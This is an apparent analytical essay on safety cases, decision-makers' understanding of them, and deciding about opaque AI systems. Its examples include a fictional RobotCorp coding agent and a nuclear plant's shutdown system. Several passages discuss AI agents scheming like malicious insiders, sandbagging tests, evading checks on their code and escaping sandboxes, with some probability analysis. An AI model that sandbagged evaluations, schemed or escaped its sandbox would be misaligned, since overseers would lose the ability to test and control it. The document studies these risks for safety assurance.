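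RobotCorp had two further problems. DeepMind's claim was about use inside Google, under Google's oversight, and a customer who buys the model doesn't get that oversight. The reviewers had also assumed a harm threshold of $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit.

#### How the decision changed

The team gave up on approving the model for general use across the company and limited the agent to the product developers. It also widened its definition of the system to include the robots and the process of developing their software, so that it could count safeguards outside the AI model, such as checks on the agent's code and physical limits on the robots. Nobody had yet built or tested these safeguards, so the team narrowed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether RobotCorp's head of product development should invest in the safeguards and in evidence about them.

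The team also dropped an assumption it had inherited from DeepMind, that oversight which works on human employees will work equally well on an AI system. Nobody had quantified this assumption or knew of a relevant measurement, so no result could have counted against it. The team replaced it with a claim that RobotCorp's checks would catch at least a stated share of harmful changes planted as a test. The team had not yet set that share, but once it does, a test could show the claim to be false.

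This is the most convincing improvement in the trial. The plant's director could use the same test on any reassuring claim in her safety case. If the developer writes that the operators are well trained, she can ask how many simulated emergencies they would have to mishandle before the developer withdrew the claim.

#### What the analyses found

The search for felicitous falsehoods found four candidates in the part of the argument that came from DeepMind, such as the idea that an AI system's stealth is equivalent to a human's. None qualified. The team recorded three as defeaters and had already replaced the fourth. The search was useful for finding unsupported assumptions, although DeepMind or the reviewers had already questioned several of them. The robotics case contains no example of a team recognising a simplification that was true enough, which is a harder judgement and the one a director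 would have to rely on.

When the team checked its case for consistency, it found that it was still relying on DeepMind's argument to build confidence while calling it flawed elsewhere. It also noticed that nobody had compared the cost of the new safeguards with the benefits of the coding agent, although the decision was now about an investment.

The comparison with outside sources was the most productive. A scheming AI agent somewhat resembles an employee who turns against the company, so the team compared its case with guidance on insider risk from Britain's National Protective Security Authority. This showed that the case had missed several hazards, including that the agent might influence employees, make a malicious employee more capable, or help an outsider get into the company's systems. The case also paid little attention to leaks of commercial secrets. The team had left human misuse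 to a separate safety case, and it acknowledged that in a real project this might have been the wrong scope. It ran out of time to follow up on these findings.

Under "pathological coherence", the team wrote that it had identified none. But one of the prompts is to consider whether a case holds together only because its authors have drawn the boundary narrowly, and the insider-risk guidance had just given the team reason to suspect something similar in its own case. The team had stated its exclusions openly, but it found this weakness by reading about another field rather than through the prompt designed to reveal such weaknesses.

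#### A target from nowhere

RobotCorp's top claim was that the agent had a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The team found that this figure had no derivation. The missing derivation is one of the 18 listed objections to the case, rated moderately severe and still open.

The team had nevertheless divided the figure up. It allowed 1 in 20,000 for harm from human malice and 1 in 20,000 for everything else, and then split the latter equally between mistakes and scheming:

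1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000

The sum is correct, but in the trial the team developed an argument only about scheming and left malice and mistakes to other safety cases, so three-quarters of the permitted risk depended on arguments outside the trial. The claim about scheming covered two routes to harm, through the robots' code and through the company's own systems. The team gave the entire allowance for scheming, 1 in 40,000, to the route through the code and had not yet set a limit for the other route. Even if everything the team hoped to show about the code had been true, the limits would not have added up to the top claim.

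A derivation would have shown the director of such a company what the number was for. If RobotCorp renewed the claim every three months, the permitted chance of unacceptable harm would be about 1 in 2,500 a year. That might be reasonable for a loss of just over $10 million but far too high for a death, and the same limit applies to both because both count as unacceptable harm. HSE's limits don't show whether the figure is acceptable, because they apply to the risk for one person, whereas RobotCorp's figure covers everyone who works near its robots. The 1 in 10,000 for the plant's shutdown system is at least the developer's estimate, so the director can ask what evidence it is based on. RobotCorp's figure is the amount of risk allowed, so she would have to ask who chose it and why.

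### How much weight the trial can bear

The trial shows that a small team can carry out many of these analyses and learn something from them. It is too early to conclude, as Barrett and colleagues do, that the method is applicable now, even if they mean only that teams could start using it while improving it.

The method's developers helped run the trial and write it up, so they had reason to look for benefits. The review of DeepMind's case was not fully independent either, since Barrett led it and Bloomfield took part. The participants who played decision-makers had themselves worked on the Understanding Basis, whereas a plant director usually has to understand a document that other people wrote. These participants also devised tests of their own understanding but did not take them. And since RobotCorp doesn't exist, nobody faced pressure from a launch date or risked losing their job.

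The team left out some of the most demanding work. It did not analyse the residual risk or its confidence in the case, because the case was too immature. It could not assess the evidence for the new safeguards, because nobody had gathered any, and for the part inherited from DeepMind it used the reviewers' earlier assessment. An Understanding Basis is supposed to show that understanding is sufficient for a decision, and the trial stopped before the team could show this for deploying the agent. A decision to spend money on more evidence needs less, but the comparison of costs and benefits was missing even for that decision.

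There was also no comparison group. A second team might have found the same problems by spending the same 12 weeks on an ordinary safety review of the same coding agent. The team had already judged DeepMind's case inadequate, thought of alternative decisions and limited the agent to product developers before it began looking for felicitous falsehoods or comparing the case with outside sources, so a conventional review was enough to get that far. Barrett and colleagues could plausibly answer that a conventional team would have tried to patch the argument, and that their method encouraged this one to question the decision. Only a comparison could show whether that is true.

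### Another document to sign

One objection to the Understanding Basis is that it adds paperwork to a problem that paperwork helped to cause. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce wants safety cases to serve the companies that run nuclear sites, as originally intended, and to stop being "a paper exercise for regulatory approval". It complains that people use complex procedures to protect themselves, excusing poor outcomes by pointing out how well they followed the process. A director whose reactor overheated could use an Understanding Basis the same way, by producing a file which concluded that the understanding was sufficient.

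The timing is also awkward, because companies would be asked for an Understanding Basis, a Decision Basis and a personal statement while they are trying to shorten their safety cases. The government intends to carry out the Taskforce's recommendations by the end of 2027, according to Reed Smith's *UK Government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. S&P Global reports that Britain's chief nuclear inspector expects simplifying safety cases to require a change of mindset among both regulators and companies. Bloomfield acknowledges that the relationship between the Understanding Basis and the safety case needs further work, so it is not yet clear how much of the material would appear twice.

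Barrett and colleagues describe the extra analyses as relatively modest, but the trial is not enough to estimate how much work they would take. The team started with an argument that other people had already spent four person-months reviewing, and it left out the analyses that depend on real evidence. A nuclear company whose safety case is in another format would also have to convert it first.

Their main reply to the objection is that the analyses led the team to change the decision, the system and the argument. The team also saved effort by abandoning lines of argument as soon as it found serious objections to them. This is the right kind of reply, because a document is mere paperwork only if nothing would have been different without it. The team also recommends shortening any future version of the case by deleting the argument it inherited from DeepMind, which is the subject of 11 of the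 18 objections on its list.

But the reply depends on evidence that the new analyses made the difference, and much of the redesign came from ordinary reviewing. The comparison with insider-risk guidance was new and revealed real omissions, but the trial ended before these findings affected the design. The redesign also doesn't prove that the design improved, because nobody tested whether the new safeguards would work.

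How a company uses the document probably matters more than what it contains. The reviewers of DeepMind's case similarly argue that a safety case builds understanding only in an organisation that uses it for that purpose, rather than producing it for compliance. If the plant's engineers start the Understanding Basis while they are still choosing sensors, a question about shared causes of failure can lead them to buy from two manufacturers. If they write it in the week before start-up, the sensors are already installed, and the question comes too late to affect which ones they buy.

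## Testing whether the decision-maker understands

In a useful test of whether the plant's director understands her shutdown system, she has to apply her understanding and somebody else marks the result. Asking her whether she understands it is simplest, but she might answer honestly and still be wrong, because people misjudge how much they could explain.

### Why self-report fails

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an error they called the illusion of explanatory depth. They first tested graduate students at Yale, then repeated the experiment with undergraduates. Gaviria and Corredor summarise the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024). Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step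 explanations of how four of these worked. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after trying to explain them. Later researchers calculated from two of the experiments that the drop was 0.49 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a typical rating before the explanation was higher than about 69 per cent of ratings after it. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

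A shutdown system is a mechanism, so the director should expect to overrate her grasp of it. Training may not prevent this. Matthew Fisher and Keil, cited by Gaviria and Corredor, found that graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree subject, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. A director with a physics degree might therefore be most overconfident about the reactor core.

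Researchers don't agree on what causes the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor had earlier found it to be stronger for things people feel they ought to know, which would be a problem for directors. But the effect did not reappear in their new experiment, which analysed results from 255 students.

It is also unclear what the ratings measure. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. A director who rates her understanding six out of seven may be rating her ability to use the control panel. In the three preregistered studies of *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who had tried to explain how a zip works then reported knowing less about how snow forms. Trying to explain something may therefore make people more modest in general, without showing them any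 particular gap in their knowledge.

If the director lowers her rating of her own understanding after explaining the system, the company still doesn't know which part she has failed to grasp. It can learn more from the explanation itself, provided that someone who knows the system checks it.

### Whether the feeling of understanding is worth anything

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to the truth. Overconfidence can produce this feeling, as can hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, once you know how something turned out, that you could have predicted it. A false explanation can therefore feel as satisfying as a true one. Trout concluded that an explanation is good because it describes the world accurately, regardless of how it feels to the person who accepts it.

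Grimm replied in *Reliability and the Sense of Understanding* (2009) that the feeling of understanding can be reliable if a person's background beliefs are accurate. For example, a mechanic with a correct picture of how engines work tends to find the true explanation of a breakdown satisfying and a false one odd.

Grimm's reply is convincing for familiar problems, such as why a pump has stopped. It doesn't help with slow overheating, because the director's picture of the core comes from the plant model, and the model's accuracy is in doubt. An explanation that fits the model will feel right to her whether or not the model is accurate. Asking the assessor how sure he feels won't solve the problem either. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may well suffer from this illusion, like everyone else.

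### The Personal Understanding Statement

Bloomfield proposed the Personal Understanding Statement, and Barrett and colleagues worked it out in detail. In it, the decision-maker argues for their own understanding much as a developer argues for the safety of a system. The top claim is that their understanding is sufficient to make a named decision using a named Understanding Basis. Four smaller claims support it, one for each thing the decision-maker has to understand.

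To claim that they grasp a part directly, and are not taking it on trust, the decision-maker must be able to reconstruct, explain and defend it themselves. They support these claims by showing five abilities:

| Ability | What the decision-maker must do | An example at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace why the main claims follow from the evidence | Say why the code review supports the claim about the software but not the choice of temperature limits |
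| Explain | Turn the formal argument into a connected account in their own words | Tell a new operator why the plant has two temperature sensors |
| Predict | Say how the case would change if the facts changed | Say which claims would weaken if a new fuel conducted heat less well |
| Challenge | Think of plausible objections and notice simplifications that carry too much weight | Ask what could disable both sensors at once |
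| Revise | Say how the case would have to change to support the decision, and whether that is feasible | Say which tests the developer must run before the reactor goes to full power |

The director also records in the statement any nagging sense that something doesn't fit. This prompts a search for an unexamined assumption or an awkward fact that someone has played down. If her unease remains after the search, it becomes a defeater. If it goes away, she records that too.

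This largely avoids Trout's criticism, because unease only starts an inquiry and nobody counts the absence of unease as evidence. In the robotics trial, one participant became wary because the argument looked so complete, noting that a well-built argument can make people feel they understand it before they do. But a director with the illusion of explanatory depth will feel no unease, so the company learns very little from a blank entry.

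### Explaining, predicting and finding planted errors

Barrett and colleagues devised tests for the imaginary robotics company, and the plant could adapt most of them. In one, the decision-maker explains the argument in broad terms, without help, to a colleague who doesn't know it. The decision-maker passes if the colleague can then restate the argument without a second explanation. In a harder version, the decision-maker explains the system without notes and then answers questions for 15 minutes, and fails if they resort to "the case says so".

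They also write one page about the system and its risks for a production-line worker with no background in safety assurance. The worker must be able to answer basic questions after reading it. An expert checks the page for simplifications that make it easier to understand but misleading or wrong.

To test whether the decision-maker can predict the effects of changes to the system, an expert prepares six changes and keeps them secret until the test. At RobotCorp, one change might be halving the number of people who check the coding agent's work. For each change, the decision-maker says how the hazards would shift and which claims would weaken. Passing requires at least five correct or well-reasoned answers, and any confident but wrong answer goes into the register of things the decision-maker doesn't understand.

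How much a pass shows depends on how likely people at different levels are to get it. If a director has an even chance of getting each answer right, and the answers are independent, her chance of passing is

6 × (1/2)⁶ + (1/2)⁶ = 7/64

or about 1 in 9. A director who gets 80 per cent of such questions right passes about two times in three. So the test would fail a third of fairly knowledgeable directors and let through a ninth of those who know very little. With twenty changes instead of six, it could separate the two groups much better, but it would take an expert far longer to prepare.

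The pass mark also gives all six changes equal weight. A director could answer five questions about staffing and suppliers correctly, get the one about slow overheating wrong, and still pass. Entering the mistake in the register helps, because she then has to say whether her decision depends on it. But only confident mistakes have to be entered, and she may have been unsure of her answer.

In another prediction test, the decision-maker writes down what they expect and how sure they are before each new test result arrives. They must then be able to trace every surprise to a gap they had already listed. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, similarly recommends that scientists preregister their predictions so that they can't adjust them afterwards. For the plant's director, the advantage is that the commissioning tests will supply the questions, so nobody has to invent them.

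Two tests check whether the decision-maker can raise objections and find errors. In the first, the decision-maker has 90 minutes to go through the system without automated help, using prompts such as "partial", "assumed" and "deferred". They must produce at least two credible objections that nobody has recorded. In the second, an expert plants two or three serious errors in a plausible analysis of the system, without telling the decision-maker how many. To pass, the decision-maker must find and explain every error, but well-argued false alarms don't count against them.

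Barrett and colleagues designed these tests but did not run them. They had not yet designed a test for one of the five abilities, revising the safety justification. So nobody knows how many competent people would pass, or whether those who pass make better decisions.

The marking also needs to be more independent. Participants would mark their own answers on five of the 16 tests about the decision and the choice of decision. In one of these, they state what a rival company would gain and lose by deploying the same AI system without further controls. A decision-maker who overrates their understanding will probably overrate that answer too. The project group would mark several other tests by consensus, and its members may share the decision-maker's blind spots. An outside marker would cost more, but without one these tests are a form of self-report.

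### What patients and expert reviewers can do

Doctors have more experience than engineers in testing whether someone understands a risk. In a method called teach-back, a patient explains the important points of a proposed operation in their own words, and the doctor corrects any misunderstanding. Fink and colleagues tested this in *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010), a randomised trial with 575 patients at American veterans' hospitals. Patients who repeated the information scored about 71 per cent on a later comprehension test, compared with 68 per cent for those given the usual consent procedure.

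The gain is small, and the patients who used teach-back still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong. Repeating what a doctor has said is also easier than working out what would follow if the facts were different. A director could repeat all four of the developer's claims correctly and still not know how a new fuel would affect them. Teach-back is a reasonable first check because it catches gross misunderstandings with little effort, but passing it is much weaker evidence of understanding than passing the prediction test.

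Researchers have also planted errors in work that experts review. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues sent three papers to 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. Each paper contained nine major and five minor planted errors. In the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors. Training made little difference.

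If a director found each planted error as often as those reviewers did, about 29 per cent of the time, she would find both of two errors 8 per cent of the time and all of three about 2 per cent of the time. She should do better, because she knows the errors are there and has the expert's full attention. Even so, requiring directors to find every error might fail almost everyone, including people who understand the plant very well. A company should try the test on experienced assessors before it sets a pass mark for directors.

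Planted errors can also help a company estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose the director finds two of three planted errors and four real ones. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, she has found about two-thirds of them, so there should be about six, including two she missed. That assumption is doubtful, because an expert can plant only the kinds of error that experts already know about. If the people who wrote the document had never thought of slow overheating, nobody would have planted an error involving it.

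### Whether AI assistance weakens understanding

Bloomfield suggests testing whether reviewers can still defend a safety argument after losing their automated tools. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, ran a similar test with 78 novice programmers, who were either students of computing and related subjects or had recently finished a short intensive coding course. Each had up to 90 minutes to build a web application for course enrolment.

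One group worked without AI, another used the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and a third used the same model but had to explain the logic of each block of generated code before adding it to the program. A second AI model scored each explanation out of five, rejected any that scored below three, and gave questions to guide the next attempt. People needed 2.4 attempts on average, and most rejected explanations just repeated the instructions or the names in the code.

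Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and planted a fault in each participant's own program. The program no longer waited for the database to confirm an enrolment, so a course could appear on the screen and vanish when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to repair the fault.

| Group | Average score of the finished program | People who repaired the fault |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65 per cent | 18 of 26 |
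| Unrestricted AI | 92 per cent | 6 of 26 |
| AI with required explanations | 89 per cent | 16 of 26 |

The two AI groups wrote about equally good programs, so nobody could have told from the finished work which group understood it. Bloomfield fears the same will happen with safety cases. Sankaranarayanan calls the gap between a system's complexity and its owner's understanding of it "epistemic debt", because the owner faces the consequences later, when something needs repair.

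The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had 26 people. The repair rates of the two AI groups differ by 38 percentage points, with a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 14 to 63 points.

The explanations may also have helped less than the experiment suggests. The prompt asked participants how their code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the data a program keeps as it runs, and the planted fault was in one of these updates. The prompt may therefore have pointed people towards the fault. Of those in the third group who fixed it, 64 per cent said the prompt was the only reason they knew where to look. That group had also spent longer on the program, about 65 minutes compared with 48, and Sankaranarayanan accepts that the delay itself may have helped. In a fairer test, the fault would have been in a kind of code that the prompt didn't mention.

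Six people who used AI freely did repair the fault. They had asked the AI for explanations an average of 4.2 times while building the program, compared with 0.4 times for those who failed. They may have learned from the answers, or people who ask such questions may be better programmers. Asking for explanations takes little effort, so a director could reasonably do it when an AI tool summarises a safety case for her.

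Sankaranarayanan also cites a randomised study by Shen and Tamkin of professional developers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI assistance did 17 per cent worse on measures of understanding, reading code and debugging, and were not significantly faster. Since these were professionals, the problem isn't confined to beginning programmers, though they were all new to that library.

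In a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants, AI improved the quality and speed of work on tasks it could do well, but on tasks beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The consultants could not tell beforehand which tasks were which. Because the study measured correct answers, it is more direct evidence of misplaced trust than of lost understanding.

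None of these people were deciding whether to start a reactor, but the results still give a company reason to test directors without their tools. A director who reads only AI summaries is in much the same position as the novice who accepts code without reading it. She most needs her own understanding when the tool has left something out, because she then has to notice the omission herself. This is true even if directors will always have the tools, just as engineers always have calculators.

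### When a decision-maker may rely on others

No director could pass these tests on every part of a nuclear plant. Keil (2003) notes in *Folkscience* that people get by with a shallow grasp of the world partly because they can judge and rely on a division of intellectual labour. Warranted deference is the formal version of this in a Personal Understanding Statement. Barrett and colleagues treat it as an understanding claim that the director has to justify like any other.

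The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a novice can choose between experts without sharing their expertise. The evidence he considered included an expert's past record, interests and biases, whether other experts agree, and how well the expert answers opponents.

An expert's record is the best evidence when results come in quickly, as they do for weather forecasters. It is much weaker for people who judge rare failures. Suppose the assessor has approved 40 plants, each of which has run for ten years with one demand a year and no failure of its shutdown system. If every system failed once in 10,000 demands, as claimed, the chance of such a clean record would be 96 per cent. If every system was ten times worse, it would still be 67 per cent. The confirmation measure K is then

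(0.96 − 0.67) / (0.96 + 0.67) ≈ 0.18

which is weak support for forty approvals. The company could learn more in a week by planting errors in an old safety case and seeing how many he finds.

An independent assessor should not gain from approving the plant, and his knowledge should not all come from the people he is checking. Goldman pointed out that a guru's followers add nothing by agreeing with him if they would have agreed whatever he said. Likewise, a second assessor who uses the developer's plant model adds nothing by agreeing with the developer.

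The director can also watch the assessor respond to challenges. She might invite an engineer from another company to criticize the plant model, and see whether the assessor answers the objection or changes the subject. Goldman acknowledged that a quick and fluent answer may reflect skill in debate rather than knowledge. She can reduce this risk by asking the assessor for specifics that someone else can check, such as which test result would have made him reject the safety case.

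### Where a chain of trust ends

The chief executive of the director's company is further from the evidence than the director. Barrett and colleagues describe a chief executive who defers to a chief technology officer, who defers to a head of research, who defers to safety engineers. They ask what would justify such a chain but do not answer.

Suppose a chain of trust runs through four people, and trust in each has a 5 per cent chance of being misplaced. If these chances are independent, the chance that the chain is broken somewhere is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. Adding a second, separate chain reduces the chance that both are broken to about 3 per cent. But if both chains end with the same engineer, the figure is about 7 per cent, because a mistake by that engineer breaks both. The 5 per cent is invented, but whatever the figure, a long chain is more likely to fail than any one of its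 links.

A chain of trust can justify a decision only if it leads to someone who understands the matter directly and can show the evidence. If the safety engineers trust the developer's model because the assessor approved it, and the assessor approved it because the engineers were using it, nobody has examined the model, even though each can give a reason for trusting it. The Nimrod's project team had a similar problem when it relied on an adviser that had not read the reports.

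A chief executive can check whether anyone at the company directly understands a safety claim, even without learning reactor physics. One way would be to pick a claim, such as that the plant never heats up slowly, and ask each person in turn who told them and why they believed it. At this plant, the questions would lead to a computer model that nobody has compared with a working reactor. The chief executive wouldn't know how serious that is, but would know that the company couldn't rely on anyone's direct understanding of the claim.

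One of Barrett and colleagues' tests fits this situation. A decision-maker who accepted a risk on the technical team's word learns that the team didn't adequately understand it, and has to say how this affects the decision. A chief executive who can't answer has probably never considered what they were trusting the team for.

Some judgments should stay with the chief executive. The engineers may know nothing about the town's old gas boilers or the company's other ways of supplying heat. If the chief executive defers to them even on why the company is starting the reactor this winter, it's possible that nobody has compared the alternatives.

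### When nobody has the expertise

Deference to experts cannot work if nobody understands the matter. The robotics team met this problem with one of its proposed safeguards, which had no established practice behind it. The team recorded this as an objection that trust in experts could not resolve, because no one had the relevant experience. Barrett and colleagues found the same difficulty when they considered how heads of government might judge an argument about machines far more intelligent than people. They expected leaders to focus on whether someone else really understands the subject, but nobody can have shown competence with systems that don't exist yet.

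If a plant is the first of a new type, the assessor's experience with 40 older plants may be very weak evidence about how the new core behaves, even if it is good evidence of his diligence. It is still tempting for the director to accept a reputation earned in a neighbouring field instead of testing the assessor's understanding.

The director can instead rely more on the containment building, as she might for any unknown hazard. Engineers who have never seen the new core may have tested many such buildings and can say what pressure this one would withstand. She may then have good reason to trust their estimate, but not to assume that the core will never exceed that pressure.

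## Deciding about systems whose inner workings are not understood

A strong containment building lets the director run a reactor even if nobody fully understands its core. The gap in understanding can be much larger with AI. Suppose the developer offers to replace the shutdown system's fixed limits with a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers set during training. The network reads 200 sensors and stops the reaction when it predicts overheating. In simulations it acts sooner than the fixed limits do, but not even the developer can say which patterns in the readings it responds to.

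The director can still learn how the network behaves, meaning which readings make it act, and what surrounds it, such as the operators and the containment building. She can't learn its mechanism, the steps that lead from the readings to the decision. She doesn't know how the code-review software works either, but she can rely on its developers, who do, whereas nobody knows how the network works.

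People who know a system's mechanism can predict what it will do in conditions they haven't tested. An engineer who reads the instruction "act above 350 degrees" in a computer's program knows that the computer will act on a reading of 351, however slowly the temperature rose. If a neural network did the same job, someone would have to simulate a slow rise, then a slow rise with one faulty sensor, and so on. Knowing a system's behaviour can therefore replace knowing its mechanism only if the tests cover the conditions of use, or if the system's surroundings limit the harm in conditions the tests missed.

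### What drug trials can show

Doctors have long used treatments they couldn't explain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't work out how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971. Researchers still disagree about exactly how general anaesthetics make people unconscious. Regulators can approve a drug with an unknown mechanism if trials show that it works and that its risks are acceptable.

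In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug. If the trial is large, the two groups should be alike in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so the drug is the best explanation for any substantial difference in their outcomes. A trial can also put an upper bound on how common a side effect is likely to be. If a drug caused a reaction in one person in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases among 3,000 people who took it would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent.

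Applying these results to later patients depends on several conditions, all of which can fail for AI.

A drug trial's results apply to later patients only if the drug stays the same. Every tablet contains the compound tested in the trial, but an AI developer may retrain its model or connect it to new tools after the tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* adds that developers are actively trying to give their models some of the abilities whose absence makes the models seem safe, such as awareness of their own situation, because these abilities make the models more useful products.

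The results of a drug trial apply only to patients who resemble those in the trial. Thalidomide went on sale in 1957 as a sedative and seemed safe for adults, but it caused severe malformations in thousands of children whose mothers took it during pregnancy. The typical use of a general-purpose AI model is hard to define, since the same model may draft a letter and then change a bank's software.

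Harm has to appear gradually enough for people to respond. If a drug injures one patient in 1,000, doctors may notice the first cases and stop prescribing it. Copies of an AI model share flaws, so one unusual input could make thousands of them fail on the same day.

Finally, an AI model, unlike a drug, might detect that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, even if nobody programmed it to. Researchers call this sandbagging. Volkswagen programmed a similar behaviour into diesel cars, using software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

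The confirmation measure K shows how much sandbagging matters. Suppose the claim is that a model can't carry out cyberattacks, and the evidence is that it has failed a long series of tests. A model without the ability would always fail. A model with it would almost certainly pass at least one test, unless it sandbagged them all, which has a probability of s. K is then close to

(1 − s) / (1 + s)

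If s is 0.01, K is 0.98 and the failures are excellent evidence. If s is 0.5, K is 0.33, and more tests of the same kind won't raise it.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy between Volkswagen's laboratory and road emissions by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, without examining the software. Behavioural evidence can therefore be good even for a system that cheats, as long as the system can't detect the test. This condition is much harder to meet for an AI model, which may detect small differences between a test and real work.

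The plant's network only reads sensors, so there is no particular reason to suspect it of sandbagging. The director's main doubt is whether the simulated demands resemble the real ones, which is the problem thalidomide illustrates. The comparison with medicines is much more reassuring for a narrow tool like this than for a general-purpose agent.

### Building safety around the opaque part

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that people can't achieve near-complete understanding of AI components. They would therefore trust those components as little as possible and surround them with simpler systems that check them. Their *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) calls this "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI".

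At the plant, the developer could keep the fixed limits and let the network only trigger additional shutdowns. The network could then stop the reactor unnecessarily, which would be serious for the town in January, but it could not prevent a shutdown triggered by the fixed limits. The director's decision about overheating would no longer depend on how the network works. She would still have to make sure that technicians didn't neglect the fixed limits just because the network always acted first.

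This arrangement is possible because "too hot" is easy to define. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that checking gets harder as AI does more of a system's work. In a self-driving car, the program that checks whether the road is clear may itself need AI to see the road, so they want this checker to differ from the main software. For an assistant that writes programs or letters, even specifying what counts as a correct result is hard.

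Some engineers already work this way. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one practitioner advises, "Don't mention it's AI; box it in and prove it". Another, who works in telecommunications, wants one AI system to produce the code and a separate one to produce its safeguards, for the same reason that programmers shouldn't be the only testers of their own work. But a third says assurance methods are two, three or four steps behind deployment, so engineers may be relying on constraints that nobody yet knows how to verify.

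AI agents may also break out of sandboxes, the isolated environments in which people test them. If an agent can leave its sandbox, nobody can list everything it might affect. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2026 security incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face as evidence that such escapes may happen. They take this as a reason to question how well people understand the controls around AI, as well as the AI itself.

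Bloomfield and Rushby could reply that the incident calls for stronger enclosures, which they recommend. This is reasonable, but a strong enclosure is easier to build for some systems than for others. The plant's network has no connection through which it could change the fixed limits, whereas a coding agent needs access to other software to do its job.

Bloomfield and Rushby also say that developers should stop trying to align AI models, meaning to make the models themselves pursue what people want. They call alignment intractable for opaque systems because training leaves huge numbers of individually rare defects. That is a good reason not to rely on training alone, but if training makes a model attempt less harm, the safeguards have less to catch. In the same paper, they call internal improvements "welcome and necessary" though insufficient.

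### Looking inside the model

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues for understanding how AI systems work internally. Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained neural network. He calls people's ignorance of how their own AI systems work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" and hopes for something like a very accurate MRI scan of a model.

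He argues that training could make a model able to deceive people and inclined to seek power, although nobody had programmed either trait. He wrote that there was no solid evidence of this in realistic settings, partly because researchers can't detect a model's deceitful thoughts as they occur. An honest model and one that is waiting for an opportunity to deceive could act identically in every test. More tests of the same kind therefore can't reduce s, the chance of undetected sandbagging, but a scan that told the two models apart would.

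People took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, so calling our ignorance of AI models "unprecedented" sounds too strong. But nobody designed the human body, whereas companies build these models and still can't explain them. That is a better reason for concern than ignorance alone, because the same companies can choose whether to build the next model.

According to Barrett and colleagues, researchers have not yet devised the techniques needed to inspect all the goals a model has learned. If regulators required such a scan today, they would in effect ban the most capable models, including Anthropic's. Someone who thinks the danger is great enough might accept a ban, but they would have to justify it by the size of the danger, because no scan yet exists to separate safe models from unsafe ones.

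People would also have to learn to read the scan. Radiologists know what a tumour looks like because surgeons have operated on many patients and found tumours where the scans showed them. Researchers can run a similar check by planting a fault in a model and asking colleagues to find it. But they can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of, as with errors planted in a safety case.

Even with a complete account of the mechanism, the director would not know whether the system acts at the right temperature, just as a proof that software matches its specification does not show that the specification is right.

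### Combining methods that each fall short

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, does not side with Amodei. In his 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argued that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing would be a highly reliable way to detect deception. Researchers who look inside a model may miss its deception, and a model may fool those who study only its behaviour. He would use both methods, along with other safeguards, in the hope that one catches what another misses.

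Even a mediocre tool can help. Suppose a model capable of cyberattacks has a 0.5 chance of sandbagging the tests, and a scan would expose 60 per cent of models that sandbag. The chance that a capable model passes both the tests and the scan is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. If the scan produces no false alarms, K rises from 0.33 to 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. The gain would be much smaller if the scan detected only clumsy sandbagging that a careful tester would have noticed anyway.

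It is hard to know when to stop combining weak methods, because a developer can always add another and describe the result as safer. If all the methods depend on the model not recognising a test, five may be hardly better than one. A decision-maker can ask, for each method, which failure it would catch that the others would miss. If nobody can name one, the method shouldn't add much to her confidence.

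Bloomfield and Rushby also want several layers of defence, so they disagree with Nanda mostly about how much to expect from examining the model itself. For decisions people have to make now, Nanda's position seems the most defensible. The scan Amodei hopes for isn't available, and nobody can write a simple check for everything a general-purpose agent does. Where a simple check does exist, as at the plant, safety should depend mostly on that check.

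### Four levels of access to a system

Barrett and colleagues classify decisions by "epistemic access", which depends on whether the system exists and whether people can observe and test it in time to inform the decision. They distinguish four regimes:

| The system | What counts as evidence | What people can check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exists and can be tested directly | Measurements, tests and operating experience of the system itself | Whether the claim is right, within a stated tolerance | A temperature sensor on a test bench |
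| Exists but can't be tested exhaustively | Tests within a limited range, experience with similar systems, established theories for going beyond the tests | Part of the claim, with some doubt remaining | The plant's neural network |
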